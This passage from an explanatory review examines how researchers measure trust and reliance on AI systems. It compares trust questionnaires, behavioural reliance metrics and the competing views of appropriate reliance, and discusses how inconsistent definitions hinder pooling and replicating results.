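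Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70 across all responses. Part of this correlation comes from mixing good and bad systems, because each video of a bad system lowered trust and raised distrust. The means and standard deviations in the paper imply that the correlation was about −.46 among people who had watched the same video. Someone who trusted a system more than other viewers did tended to distrust it less, but there were many exceptions.

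### The same items with a different conclusion

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) also tested the 12 items, using written scenarios. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read about one AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The first study varied how well the system performed, and the second varied its integrity, meaning whether it treated the user fairly. In every comparison, combined trust scores were much higher for the better system, by at least one and a half standard deviations.

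The scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations, even after the researchers controlled for which scenario people had read. People who were generally inclined to trust machines tended to score higher, but being generally inclined to trust other people mostly made no detectable difference. If this holds up, Mayer and colleagues' idea of a propensity to trust would apply to machines only as a trait separate from the propensity to trust people.

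McGrath and colleagues also found two factors that largely matched the favourable and unfavourable items. In the first study, "I am wary" was related to both factors, perhaps because people can sensibly be wary of a system they trust. In the second study, the model fitted better when wariness was grouped with the unfavourable items, as Scharowski and colleagues group it.

Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against reversing the unfavourable items and adding them to the rest, but McGrath and colleagues kept the combined score, mainly because alpha was high for all 12 items together. That is a weak reason, because two clearly separate groups of items produced the same alpha, .94, in the example above. McGrath and colleagues also compared two versions of the two-factor model but did not test either against a one-factor model, so their analysis is less informative about whether a single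 score is adequate.

To save time in experiments that measure trust repeatedly, McGrath and colleagues selected three items from the full questionnaire as a short form. The items cover confidence, reliability and trust itself ("I can trust the AI assistant"). Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, compared the two versions. Better systems scored higher on both, and both predicted intentions about equally well. Scores on the short form also reflected differences in fairness, although none of its items mentions integrity.

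The short form has no unfavourable items, so it can't measure distrust. It is therefore compatible with Scharowski and colleagues' advice, but its scores aren't interchangeable with the combined score. Dahl, Eriksen and Friis would score 4, 5 and 1 on its three items, compared with 4.0, 4.0 and 3.5 on all 12. A researcher who changed versions halfway through a project might conclude that Eriksen had come to trust the software more and Friis much less.

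### Does the second factor only reflect negative wording?

Both teams acknowledge that the two factors may result from how the items are worded. Some people skim and miss that an item is negative, and others tend to give high ratings to almost anything. Either habit makes the negative items correlate with each other for reasons unrelated to distrust. Scharowski and colleagues note that mixed wording has distorted the factor structure of questionnaires about usability and the look of websites.

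They reply that distrust, unlike "negative usability", has a theory behind it. Luhmann, for example, held that distrust involves stronger and more negative emotions than trust. Their results on mood seem to support this. Positive mood correlated with trust at .41 but with distrust at only −.17, while negative mood correlated with distrust at .46 and with trust at −.32. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, one would expect each mood to correlate equally strongly with both, in opposite directions.

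However, a habit of giving high ratings could produce the same pattern. People with this habit would report more trust, distrust, positive mood and negative mood. That would strengthen every positive correlation and weaken every negative one, which is how the four figures differ. The mood results therefore fit either two separate attitudes or a single attitude measured among people who use rating scales differently.

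The 12 items can't show whether the two factors reflect wording or different qualities of the system, because every distrust item is unfavourable and every trust item is favourable. A better test would add an unfavourable item about reliability, such as "The AI is unreliable", and a favourable one about honesty, such as "The AI is honest with me". If "unreliable" loaded on the same factor as "deceptive", and "honest" on the same factor as "reliable", wording would be the likelier explanation. If "unreliable" (after reversal) loaded with "reliable", and "honest" with "deceptive", the factors would seem to reflect different qualities, perhaps competence and good faith.

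Scharowski and colleagues also argue that a person can have good reason to both trust and distrust an AI system. Their example is someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its references to scientific papers. This is a good argument against asking for one overall rating, but it doesn't show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Trust depends on the task, so this person may have high trust in the chatbot for poems and low trust in it for references. A more convincing case would be someone who both trusts and distrusts a system on the same task.

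In practice, researchers can report both averages without deciding whether trust and distrust are distinct. Anyone who wants the combined score can work it out from them:

combined score = (7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)) ÷ 12

Later researchers can't recover the two averages from the combined score, so a paper that reports only the combined score omits information they may need.

### Single questions and reworded items

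Many studies measure trust with one question, as Jul and colleagues did when they asked Danish clinicians whether they trusted the fracture algorithm. A single question is quick and hardly interrupts the task, but researchers can't calculate Cronbach's alpha for it, and one misreading affects the whole score. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single questions in general, though they used one to check how risky the videos seemed because they found no suitable questionnaire.

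The validation results suggest that a single question about trust may be more precise than its critics think. The item "I can trust the AI" had a loading of .95, so it shared about 90 per cent of its variation with the trust factor. Alpha for the three-item form was .97, which by the formula above implies that its items correlate at about .92. People answer the three questions almost identically, so asking all three adds little to asking one. However, these correlations come from studies that contrasted good and bad systems, and they would probably be lower among people who all use the same reasonably good tool. McGrath and colleagues plan to report a validation of a single question in future work.

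People answering a single question also have to decide for themselves what "trust" means, as they did in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment. A longer questionnaire makes the intended meaning somewhat clearer, but it can add meanings the researcher didn't want, such as familiarity.

Vereschak and colleagues estimate that more than half of the papers that use Jian and colleagues' items change the wording. Some changes are hard to avoid, because "the system" is vague if a doctor uses several. But Scharowski and colleagues warn that even the choice between "algorithm", "computer program" and "AI" can affect how people judge a technology. Researchers who change the wording should therefore test the questionnaire again. "I can trust the AI to find wrist fractures in children" is a more useful item than "I can trust the AI", but it is different enough that good test results for the general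 item don't guarantee good results for the specific one.

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of careful rewording. The researchers translated a questionnaire about dependence on language models from English into Spanish, had someone unfamiliar with the questionnaire translate it back, and compared the result with the original. They then gave the Spanish version to 386 people and confirmed that its items formed the same two groups as in the original.

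### Questionnaires for language models

Jian and colleagues had automated systems such as aircraft controls in mind. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* argues that language models raise different issues because they can write with apparent expertise and empathy, which blurs the line between informing and persuading people. An item about whether a system is dependable may miss this, since a chatbot can be consistently persuasive and still be wrong.

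Kopka and four colleagues (2025) developed TAIGHA, a questionnaire about trust in health advice from AI, and tested it on 385 British adults who received advice about symptoms. It measures trust and distrust separately and divides each into thoughts and feelings. Researchers can therefore compare the emotional parts of trust and distrust directly, which could help test Luhmann's claim about emotion. The four-item short form still covers distrust, unlike McGrath and colleagues' three items.

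Tran and colleagues used another new questionnaire, with eight items about the language model each person used most. The items cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, ethics, transparency and accountability. Each is rated from 0 to 10, for a total out of 80, and alpha was .88. The items are more specific than Jian and colleagues', but Tran and colleagues still confuse trust with perceived trustworthiness. They call the questionnaire a measure of perceived trustworthiness, but they also call the result a trust score, and the sample items begin with "I trust". As with Madsen and Gregor's scale, different ratings can also produce the same total. A user who gives her chatbot 10 for truthfulness and 0 for privacy gets the same 10 points from those two items as one who does the opposite.

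The dependence questionnaire separates reliance on a language model for tasks from reliance on it for company, with items such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". Madsen and Gregor's trust scale has similar items about preferring to make decisions with the system and feeling a loss without it, so the choice of questionnaire could determine whether a researcher reports much the same feeling as trust or dependence. Tran and colleagues found that people who scored higher on either kind of dependence also rated their model as more trustworthy. They recruited only people who used a model almost daily or felt dependent on it, so the link may differ among occasional users.

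High trust scores also don't mean that someone uses AI well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews 24 studies on measuring competent use of generative AI, and treats trust as separate from competence. One of those studies tested what 800 Israeli adults knew about AI. Those who knew more about how to judge knowledge claims, or about AI's place in society, tended to trust generative AI less.

Verí also combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The average correlation was only .055, and the 95 per cent confidence interval (−.047 to .156) included zero. The studies all came from one research programme and concerned AI in general rather than a particular system. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with questionnaires such as Madsen and Gregor's, in which people get a higher trust score if they say they understand the system.

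Verí found no validated measure that covers all the main decisions in supervising an AI agent, such as which permissions to grant and when to stop it. The standard trust items don't cover these decisions. A programmer could truthfully rate a coding agent as reliable and dependable but still be unwilling to let it run overnight with access to her company's customer records.

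## Why trust ratings and reliance differ

The programmer who rates her coding agent as dependable but won't leave it running overnight looks trusting on a questionnaire but wary in a record of what she does. Rask, the radiologist who doubts her fracture tool but follows it on the hospital's orders, shows the opposite pattern. Researchers use both kinds of evidence, often under the same name. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) found that nearly 40 per cent of the papers they reviewed measured appropriate trust by asking people, about 26 per cent by recording what people did, and nearly 20 per cent by doing both. The rest had no user study that measured it.

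### Counting what people do

In a typical experiment on reliance, a person and an AI system answer the same questions and the researcher compares their answers. Most of the measures are simple fractions:

- *Agreement* is the share of the person's final answers that match the AI's.
- *Switching* is the number of answers the person changes to the AI's, divided by the number of cases in which the two disagreed at first.
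- *Over-reliance*, in its simplest form, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts.
- *Under-reliance* is the share of the AI's right answers that the person rejects.

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the person moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient will need six weeks in plaster, the software advises ten, and she settles on seven. The weight of advice is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. A doctor who ignored the software would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. If the advice equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case has to be left out. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down, which would give the highest scores to people who hardly moved.)

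These measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose two groups of doctors each check 100 X-rays for a broken bone, with help from software that is right on 80 of them. Both groups rate their trust in the software at 5 out of 7. Group A accepts every answer, while Group B accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Since the question is yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so Group B is right on 72 + 16 = 88 images.

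| Measure | Group A | Group B | Which group looks more trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 | Neither |
| Agreement | 100% | 76% | A |
| Over-reliance | 100% (20 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) | A |
| Under-reliance | 0% (0 of 80) | 10% (8 of 80) | A |
| Right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected | 80% | 88% | B, if the researcher means appropriate trust |

According to Mehrotra and colleagues, researchers who study appropriate trust through behaviour usually add up the right AI answers a person accepts and the wrong ones they reject, as in the last row. In a yes-or-no task, this sum is the person's accuracy. A doctor could therefore get a high score by reading X-rays well and ignoring the software.

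### What the first answer adds

Nyberg and Moen are both in Group B, and their final answers match its pattern exactly. The researcher also asked them to read each image before seeing the software's answer.

| | Nyberg | Moen |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the software's answer | 88 | 68 |
| Disagreed with the software at first | 24 | 48 |
| Changed to the software's answer | 0 | 24 |
| Agreed with the software at the end | 76 | 76 |
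| Right at the end | 88 | 88 |

Nyberg never changed an answer. His answers matched the software's 76 times because both were based on the same images. Moen changed half of the answers that differed from the software's and gained 20 correct readings. A one-step design, in which doctors see the image and the software's answer together, would record only the last two rows and make the two men look identical.

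This is why 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a design with two or more steps. But asking people for their own answer first can change how they treat the advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe the same procedure as *cognitive forcing*, a technique for reducing over-reliance. A two-step experiment may therefore underestimate how much doctors would rely on software that shows its red box straight away.

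### Relying without trust, and trust without reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. Rask does so under orders, and others have no alternative. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a driver, Mary, who doubts her GPS but uses it on an unfamiliar road because some guidance is better than none. She turns it off when she recognises a landmark. Her opinion of the device was low throughout, and she stopped using it because she now had another way to get home.

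Pressure can have the same effect. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites an experiment in which people looked at an automated task less as their workload rose, although they also trusted the automation less. They presumably had no attention to spare. *Transparent systems, opaque results* adds that a difficult task can make people depend more on the automation, sometimes even when they would do better alone, while they trust it less because it makes more mistakes on hard cases.

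A person can also trust a system without relying on it. Holm, who believes her fracture tool is accurate, may reread every image because her hospital requires it. If the patient is a child with a suspected elbow fracture, she may check an answer she expects to be right because a mistake could seriously harm the child. She may also rely on her own reading because she is better at the task than the tool.

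A user's own competence probably matters most in experiments, where participants are usually free to choose whether to use the automation. In Patton's simulations of warehouse management and of spotting hostile ships, people's use of the automation depended on the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. Suppose a senior radiologist rates her trust in the software at 6 out of 7 and her confidence in her own reading at 7, while a junior doctor rates them at 4 and 2. The junior doctor trusts the software less but will probably use it more. A study that included both kinds of doctor and correlated trust with use could find no relationship, or a negative one, even if trust affected how much each doctor used the software.

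### How closely ratings and reliance correlate

Patton reviewed studies published between 1992 and 2022 that correlated people's ratings of their trust in automation with their use of it or agreement with it. The average correlation was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, though the .71 came from six people. Patton and Wickens (2024) likewise conclude in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, a published version of the review, that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

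Trust predicted somewhat better how closely people watched the automation. In studies that tracked eye movements, the average correlation was −.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This fits philosophical accounts that tie trust to an absence of monitoring, but it rests on only three studies, one of which had six participants.

The figure of .15 comes from comparing people with one another, so it doesn't show that trust has no effect on reliance. Patton also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and in these trust and dependence tended to rise and fall together. If a hospital replaces poor software with good software, all its doctors may trust and use the software more, but the doctor who trusts it most may still be among those who use it least.

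Most of this research concerns older automation, such as warning systems. Warren and colleagues found a stronger link between trust and reliance with a language model. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and its degree of certainty, and participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Those who scored higher on a trust questionnaire used the verdict more often (r = .425, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation) and reported using the documents less (r = −.29).

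There are several reasons not to read .425 as the strength of trust's effect on reliance. Participants completed the questionnaire after the task, so they may have inferred their trust from what they had just done. Patton mentions an early suggestion by Thomas Sheridan that dependence itself raises trust, because people want to trust what they depend on. The questionnaire covers intentions as well as beliefs, and intentions are closer to behaviour. Because the design had one step, "use the AI's prediction" includes people who read both documents and reached the same verdict themselves. This was common, since 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim.

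The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI in each of its three groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). These are very unlikely to be right, because the groups did not differ in trust or in use of the prediction, so combining them could not produce a positive correlation of .425. The three figures average −.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of the documents, so they probably describe that relationship instead. Sun reports the same .425 but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", which makes the finding a correlation between two measures of reliance.

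The gap is easier to see in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first of its four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. After each discussion, they answered the question again and learned the correct answer. The students were in three groups, for which the assistant argued for the right answer in all, two or none of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, it always disagreed with the student and was right half the time.

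| Assistant's record in the first four rounds | Adopted its answer in the fifth round | Rating for reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

Most of the students took the third assistant's advice, even though they had seen it fail all four times and had rated it low. They gave the rating by saying how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, so even their stated intention to rely on it didn't match what most of them had just done. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, recommends separating trust from intended reliance for a similar reason, and also recording whether people accept, reject or check the advice.

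The students' low confidence in their own answers may help explain the 61 per cent figure. Jones and colleagues had picked a fifth question on which each student was unsure, with an average confidence of 21 per cent. They estimated that someone that unsure had about a 40 per cent chance of changing their answer anyway. In a later experiment they used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and an assistant with the same poor record persuaded participants only 21 per cent of the time. The experiments differed in other ways too, but across all four, people who were more confident at the start were harder to persuade. The students who followed bad advice may have trusted the assistant little, and their own answers not much more.

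### Whether behaviour is evidence of trust

Jones and colleagues use "trust" to mean taking advice. In their abstract, people "trusted" AI advisors 83 per cent of the time and human advisors 65 per cent. Research on driving also uses the word for behaviour. *How Can I Trust You?* describes reliance, which some researchers call "trust behavior", as the behaviour that results from trust. It predicts that a driver who trusts an automated car will leave the automation on and watch the road less.

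There are good reasons to measure trust by people's decisions rather than their ratings. Ticking a 6 on a trust scale carries no risk, whereas acting on advice means accepting the consequences if it is wrong, and several definitions make that acceptance the core of trust. Decisions are also what harm patients. Finally, people interpret the word "trust" differently, which can affect their ratings but not a record of their decisions.

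The argument against defining trust as reliance is that reliance has too many other causes. A count of accepted answers can't distinguish Rask, who will stop accepting them if the hospital drops its rule, from a colleague who believes in the tool. The definition also makes it impossible to ask whether trust leads to reliance, because it treats them as the same thing. Evidence is even more limited outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of chatbot conversations show what users type next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide. For example, a log may show that a user thanked the chatbot for advice about a tablet, but not whether she took the tablet.

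Behaviour seems most useful for showing differences in trust between conditions that are otherwise alike. Jones and colleagues assigned students to assistants at random, so the drop from 95 to 61 per cent very likely reflects the assistants' records, and the ratings fell too. The 61 per cent figure can't be interpreted in the same way, because it depends heavily on how hard the question was. Even the drop may not reflect trust, since people may only have learned how often a signal was right, as one learns to read a barometer. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare line stating an answer, people followed it less overall, but a good record increased how often they followed it by about as much as before.

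### Calibration without a common unit

To check whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare it with the system's trustworthiness, but questionnaire ratings have no unit that allows this comparison. Suppose software is right 80 per cent of the time and a doctor rates her trust in it at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71 per cent, while counting steps along the scale gives 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent. Both figures suggest that she trusts the software too little, but she may use 5 to mean "very good, with the odd mistake", which is an accurate description of the software.

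Many researchers avoid the conversion by changing the system's reliability and checking whether trust changes with it, as in Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe one experiment in which the same people worked with a system that was right 100, 67, 50 and finally 0 per cent of the time. Ferrario and Loi's objection to Jacovi's test also applies to these experiments, because trust can rise and fall with reliability and still be too high or too low.

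Another solution is to ask people to estimate a system's accuracy as a percentage, then compare their estimates with its actual accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* reports experiments that did this. People who corrected software that finds objects in photographs thought it was getting worse, and people who corrected software that sorts texts by topic thought it was getting better, but accuracy stayed constant in both cases. A rise or fall in trust ratings would not have shown that anyone was mistaken. The drawback is that a belief about accuracy is perceived trustworthiness, which most definitions distinguish from trust.

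Behaviour can be measured in natural units, such as the percentage of advice a person follows, but these can mislead. Patton notes that people sometimes follow a system about as often as it is right, a habit known as *probability matching*. This can make them less accurate, even though it looks like perfect calibration. Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no task, and a doctor who can't tell which answers are wrong rejects 20 per cent of them at random. She will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, whereas she would be right 80 per cent of the time if she accepted everything. A doctor with no skill of her own does best by accepting every answer, as Group A did.

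People also need some way to find out how good the system is. When Jones and colleagues did not tell participants the correct answers, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48 per cent of them in the final round, and one that had always been right persuaded 38 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Some researchers study whether people rely on AI appropriately, rather than whether they trust it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured this objectively, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They found three views of what appropriate reliance is and no agreed way to measure it.

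Ten studies used the *traditional view*, which is based only on the AI's answer and the person's final answer. Anything that is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance counts as appropriate.

Ten studies used the *appropriateness view*, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It counts only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when the AI is right and they are wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. Moen and the software disagreed at first in 48 cases. The software was right in 30 of these, and he switched in 22 of the 30, so his relative AI reliance is 73 per cent. It was wrong in the other 18, and he kept his answer in 16, so his relative self-reliance is 89 per cent. Nyberg never switched, so he scores 0 per cent on the first measure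 and 100 per cent on the second.

The *dominance view*, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, concerns whether the technology's influence helps or harms people's decisions. Only two studies used it. The table compares the three views' labels for the same decisions, leaving out the rare cases in which someone agrees with the AI and then changes their mind.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
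|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
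| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

When a doctor misses a fracture, sees the red box and corrects herself, the traditional label in the first row is appropriate reliance, but the dominance label is over-reliance, even though her patient benefits. If she and the software miss the same fracture independently, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing. The review's appendix has another formula for over-reliance, which divides the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by all their initial disagreements. Moen changed a right answer to a wrong one twice in 48 disagreements, so his over-reliance is 4 per cent by that formula and 20 per cent by the traditional one.

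Researchers who study reliance instead of trust don't have to define trust, but they do have to say what makes reliance appropriate, and they disagree about that too. Raees and Papangelis hold that accepting everything from a highly accurate system is not appropriate, because the user is merely complying. One could reply that it is appropriate for a user who can't tell the good answers from the bad. Counting users' decisions can't settle whether appropriate reliance requires the user to tell them apart or only to get the best achievable result.

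Disagreement over how to score reliance is still easier to deal with than disagreement over how to measure trust. If researchers record the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer for every case, anyone can later calculate all the scores above and check whether a finding depends on the choice of score. Trust questionnaires don't allow this, because nobody can convert a 5 out of 7 on one into a score on another.

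This advantage disappears when there is no agreed right answer. Nearly all the measures assume there is one, but Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has none. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* had this problem with health questions, where users often can't verify an answer and may instead have to decide whether to ask a language model at all. The study gave some of its 500 participants detailed information about the risks of language models, and the rest only a standard disclaimer. Since the researchers had no good way to score reliance, they used participants' own reports instead. The detailed information lowered people's trust by almost half a standard deviation, but it did not make them more confident about when to rely on the model.

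## How the disagreement hinders cumulative research, and proposed remedies

Research on trust in AI is hard to build on because readers often can't tell whether a study confirms, corrects or extends earlier findings. Two teams may have measured different things under the same name, or the same thing under different names.

### Three studies of one explanation

Suppose three teams test the same explanation feature in fracture software. Next to each red box, the software shows similar X-rays from earlier patients whose diagnosis is known. Each team gives the explanation to 100 doctors and withholds it from another 100. All three teams report the effect on "trust" in standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare results from different scales.

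| Team | What the team measured as trust | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First | How competent the doctors think the software is | +0.4 |
| Second | How willing they are to depend on it for their own patients | 0.0 |
| Third | How often their final answer agrees with the software's | −0.3 |

The average effect is 0.03, so a reviewer who pooled the results would conclude that the explanation hardly affects trust. But this average obscures a rise in perceived competence and a fall in agreement, and it doesn't estimate anything the teams measured. It is close to the second team's result only by coincidence.

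All three teams could be right. The similar X-rays might persuade doctors that the software is good at its job but leave them no more willing to depend on it, because the hospital would blame them for a missed fracture. Comparing the images might also help them notice when a red box is wrong, so they would agree with the software less often. A hospital could learn something from each result separately, but not from an average of the three.

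Meta-analysis, the standard method of pooling results, includes a warning statistic called *I²*, which estimates how much of the variation between results is due to something other than chance. Here it is about 84 per cent. A model that allows the true effect to differ between studies gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of roughly −0.36 to 0.43, which is compatible with a moderate fall or a moderate rise. But *I²* does not show why the results differ, and it would be just as high if the teams had all used the same questionnaire and tested different kinds of doctor.

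The reviewer could avoid averaging by accepting only one team's definition of trust, but that choice would then determine whether the explanation raised trust, lowered it or left it unchanged. Atf and Lewis's average correlation between explainability and trust is open to the same objection.

### What the most cited studies measured

Differences like those between the three teams are common. For their review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023; published in a journal in 2025) found 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in an AI system. They closely read 128 of the most cited articles, five to ten from each discipline.

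Researchers applied no theoretical model of trust in 56 of the 128 articles (44 per cent). Only six articles contained hypotheses about trust in AI derived from a theory of trust. More often, researchers added trust to a theory about something else, such as the Technology Acceptance Model, which explains people's use of a technology by how useful and how easy to use they find it. About a quarter of all 1,156 articles cite Lee and See, but Benk and colleagues found that researchers often mention such works in an introduction and don't return to them.

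The measures varied even more than the theories. Researchers used standardised questionnaires in 74 of the 128 articles and wrote their own questions in 35. Jian and colleagues' questionnaire was the most popular, with 17 uses. The other measures came from 51 sources, most of which were used in only one or two articles.

Two studies in the review measured trust very differently. In a 2015 study of self-driving cars, Choi and Ji adapted their statements about trust from research on online shopping and asked people whether such a car is dependable. In a 2012 study, Markus Zanker tested a website that recommends spa resorts and measured trust partly by asking users whether they worried about what would happen to their data. Someone who thought the website was excellent at choosing spas but careless with personal details would have scored low on that question. Choi and Ji had no equivalent statement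 about data.

Most of the 128 articles would also be hard to build on for reasons unrelated to definitions. In 108 of them, the researchers ran a single study, and in 88 they measured trust only once. A single measurement can't show whether a doctor's trust in an AI system grows with use or fades after the system's first mistake.

The figures describe influential articles, which may not be typical. Articles also take years to collect citations, so the sample probably underrepresents recent work. The review also contains at least one error that illustrates the problem it describes. It cites Zhang and colleagues' experiment as evidence that explanations can improve the calibration of trust, but in that experiment confidence scores improved calibration and explanations had no detectable effect.

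An earlier version of the review, *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), covered 538 articles up to 2021 and gave more detail on questionnaires. Of the 80 articles that Benk and colleagues read closely, 37 applied no theoretical model, a similar share to that in the later version. Sixty-eight of the 80 used questionnaires, which drew on 32 sources. Only four were designed for AI or related technology. The others came from fields such as marketing, online commerce and the study of organisations, and were about trust between people. Benk and colleagues add that it was not always clear how researchers had adapted them to AI.

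The preprint reports that 38 articles named no source for their measure of trust, but elsewhere that 8 named no source for their questionnaire. The smaller count leaves out articles without questionnaires, but there were only 12 of those, too few to explain the difference of 30. The larger count may also include the 20 articles whose researchers wrote their own questions. The published version gives neither figure, so it is safer not to cite either.

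### Several words for one construct

Researchers also use different words for what may be the same thing. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk and colleagues list "calibrated trust", "appropriate trust", "warranted trust", "contractual trust", "perceived trustworthiness" and "reliance" among the terms in use. Mehrotra and colleagues add "justified trust" and "responsible trust". Some of these terms overlap heavily, but a reviewer can't treat them as synonyms, because calibrated trust, for example, isn't always warranted.

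Differences in vocabulary affect which studies a review includes. Benk and colleagues included any article whose researchers called their measure "trust", whether it was an attitude, a belief, an intention or a behaviour, and left out articles about "reliance". If two teams both counted how often doctors accept the software's answers, but one called this trust and the other called it reliance, the review would include only the first team's article. The reviewers probably had little choice, because they began with more than 15,000 search results, and sorting these by what each team measured would have required the agreed definition that the field lacks.

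Even researchers who recommend careful terminology find it difficult to use terms consistently. Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one. A few pages later, they reverse the two definitions, using "reliance" in connection with people's freedom to ask for a recommendation and "compliance" for changing an answer after seeing one.

The word "trustworthiness" causes similar trouble. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that researchers use the word both for a property of the system and for what a person believes about it. They also conclude that the concept is contested and shaped by those with the power to define it. To check their classification, three of the reviewers independently coded a quarter of the papers. Their average agreement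 was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it suggests that careful readers can disagree about what a paper means by the term.

### When a replication fails

Suppose a fourth team repeats the first team's study with 48 doctors, asks its own question about trust, and finds no significant effect. The original result may have been a fluke. The new study may have been too small, or its doctors may have been more experienced. Or the explanation may affect perceived competence but not what the new question measured. If the fourth team had used the first team's questions, it could at least have ruled out the last possibility.

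Small samples are a serious rival explanation for failed replications. The studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed had a median of 48 participants. With 48 people split equally between two groups, researchers have only a little over a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, so many replications would fail even if everyone agreed on what trust is.

Studies that use versions of the same questionnaire may still score it differently. The researchers who translated Jian and colleagues' questionnaire into German recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, while the original treats them as opposites. If a German team follows this advice and an American team publishes only a combined score, the two teams can't compare their results directly.

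Missing details make failures even harder to diagnose. In *Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Ueno, Sawa and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field's models, measures and methods and found no standard way to measure trust in AI. They describe most of the work as "under-theorized and under-reported". The omissions were worst in Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. If researchers don't report how that person decided when to hesitate or make a mistake, another team can't reproduce the system that participants trusted.

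### One definition for everyone

The most direct remedy is for researchers to agree on a definition. Benk and colleagues argue in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* that the field needs a "unified language" to compare results. Lee and See's definition is the leading candidate because it is already the most popular, and Vereschak and colleagues favour it.

Besides a shared definition, researchers would need to agree on which questions to ask and on what participants stand to lose. Two teams could both define trust as an attitude that the software will help in an uncertain situation, but one could then ask doctors whether the software is dependable while the other asks whether they feel safe using it.

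A single definition would also exclude researchers who study other aspects of trust. Lee and See's definition is of little use to a philosopher who studies betrayal or an economist who studies how much money people hand over to a robot adviser. The exclusions might also be cultural. Benk and colleagues found that 80.5 per cent of the articles came from Western, industrialised and rich countries, judging by where the corresponding authors worked.

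*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that checklists, certificates and other tools for trustworthy AI rest on particular assumptions about what trust is. It draws instead on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others. On this view, a questionnaire that each doctor fills in alone might miss much of what matters, such as whether the software has changed how patients and staff treat one another. This is an argument against making one definition compulsory, but it doesn't show that researchers studying the same narrow question should use different ones.

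Medical researchers use a milder form of standardisation. For some diseases, they have agreed on a short list of outcomes that every trial should report, and each team can add others. Teams that study AI explanations could similarly agree to ask participants a few questions about perceived competence and willingness to depend on the system, and to count how many right and wrong answers participants accept. This would take a little of participants' time, and the teams could still disagree about which of these counts as trust.

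### A definition for each context

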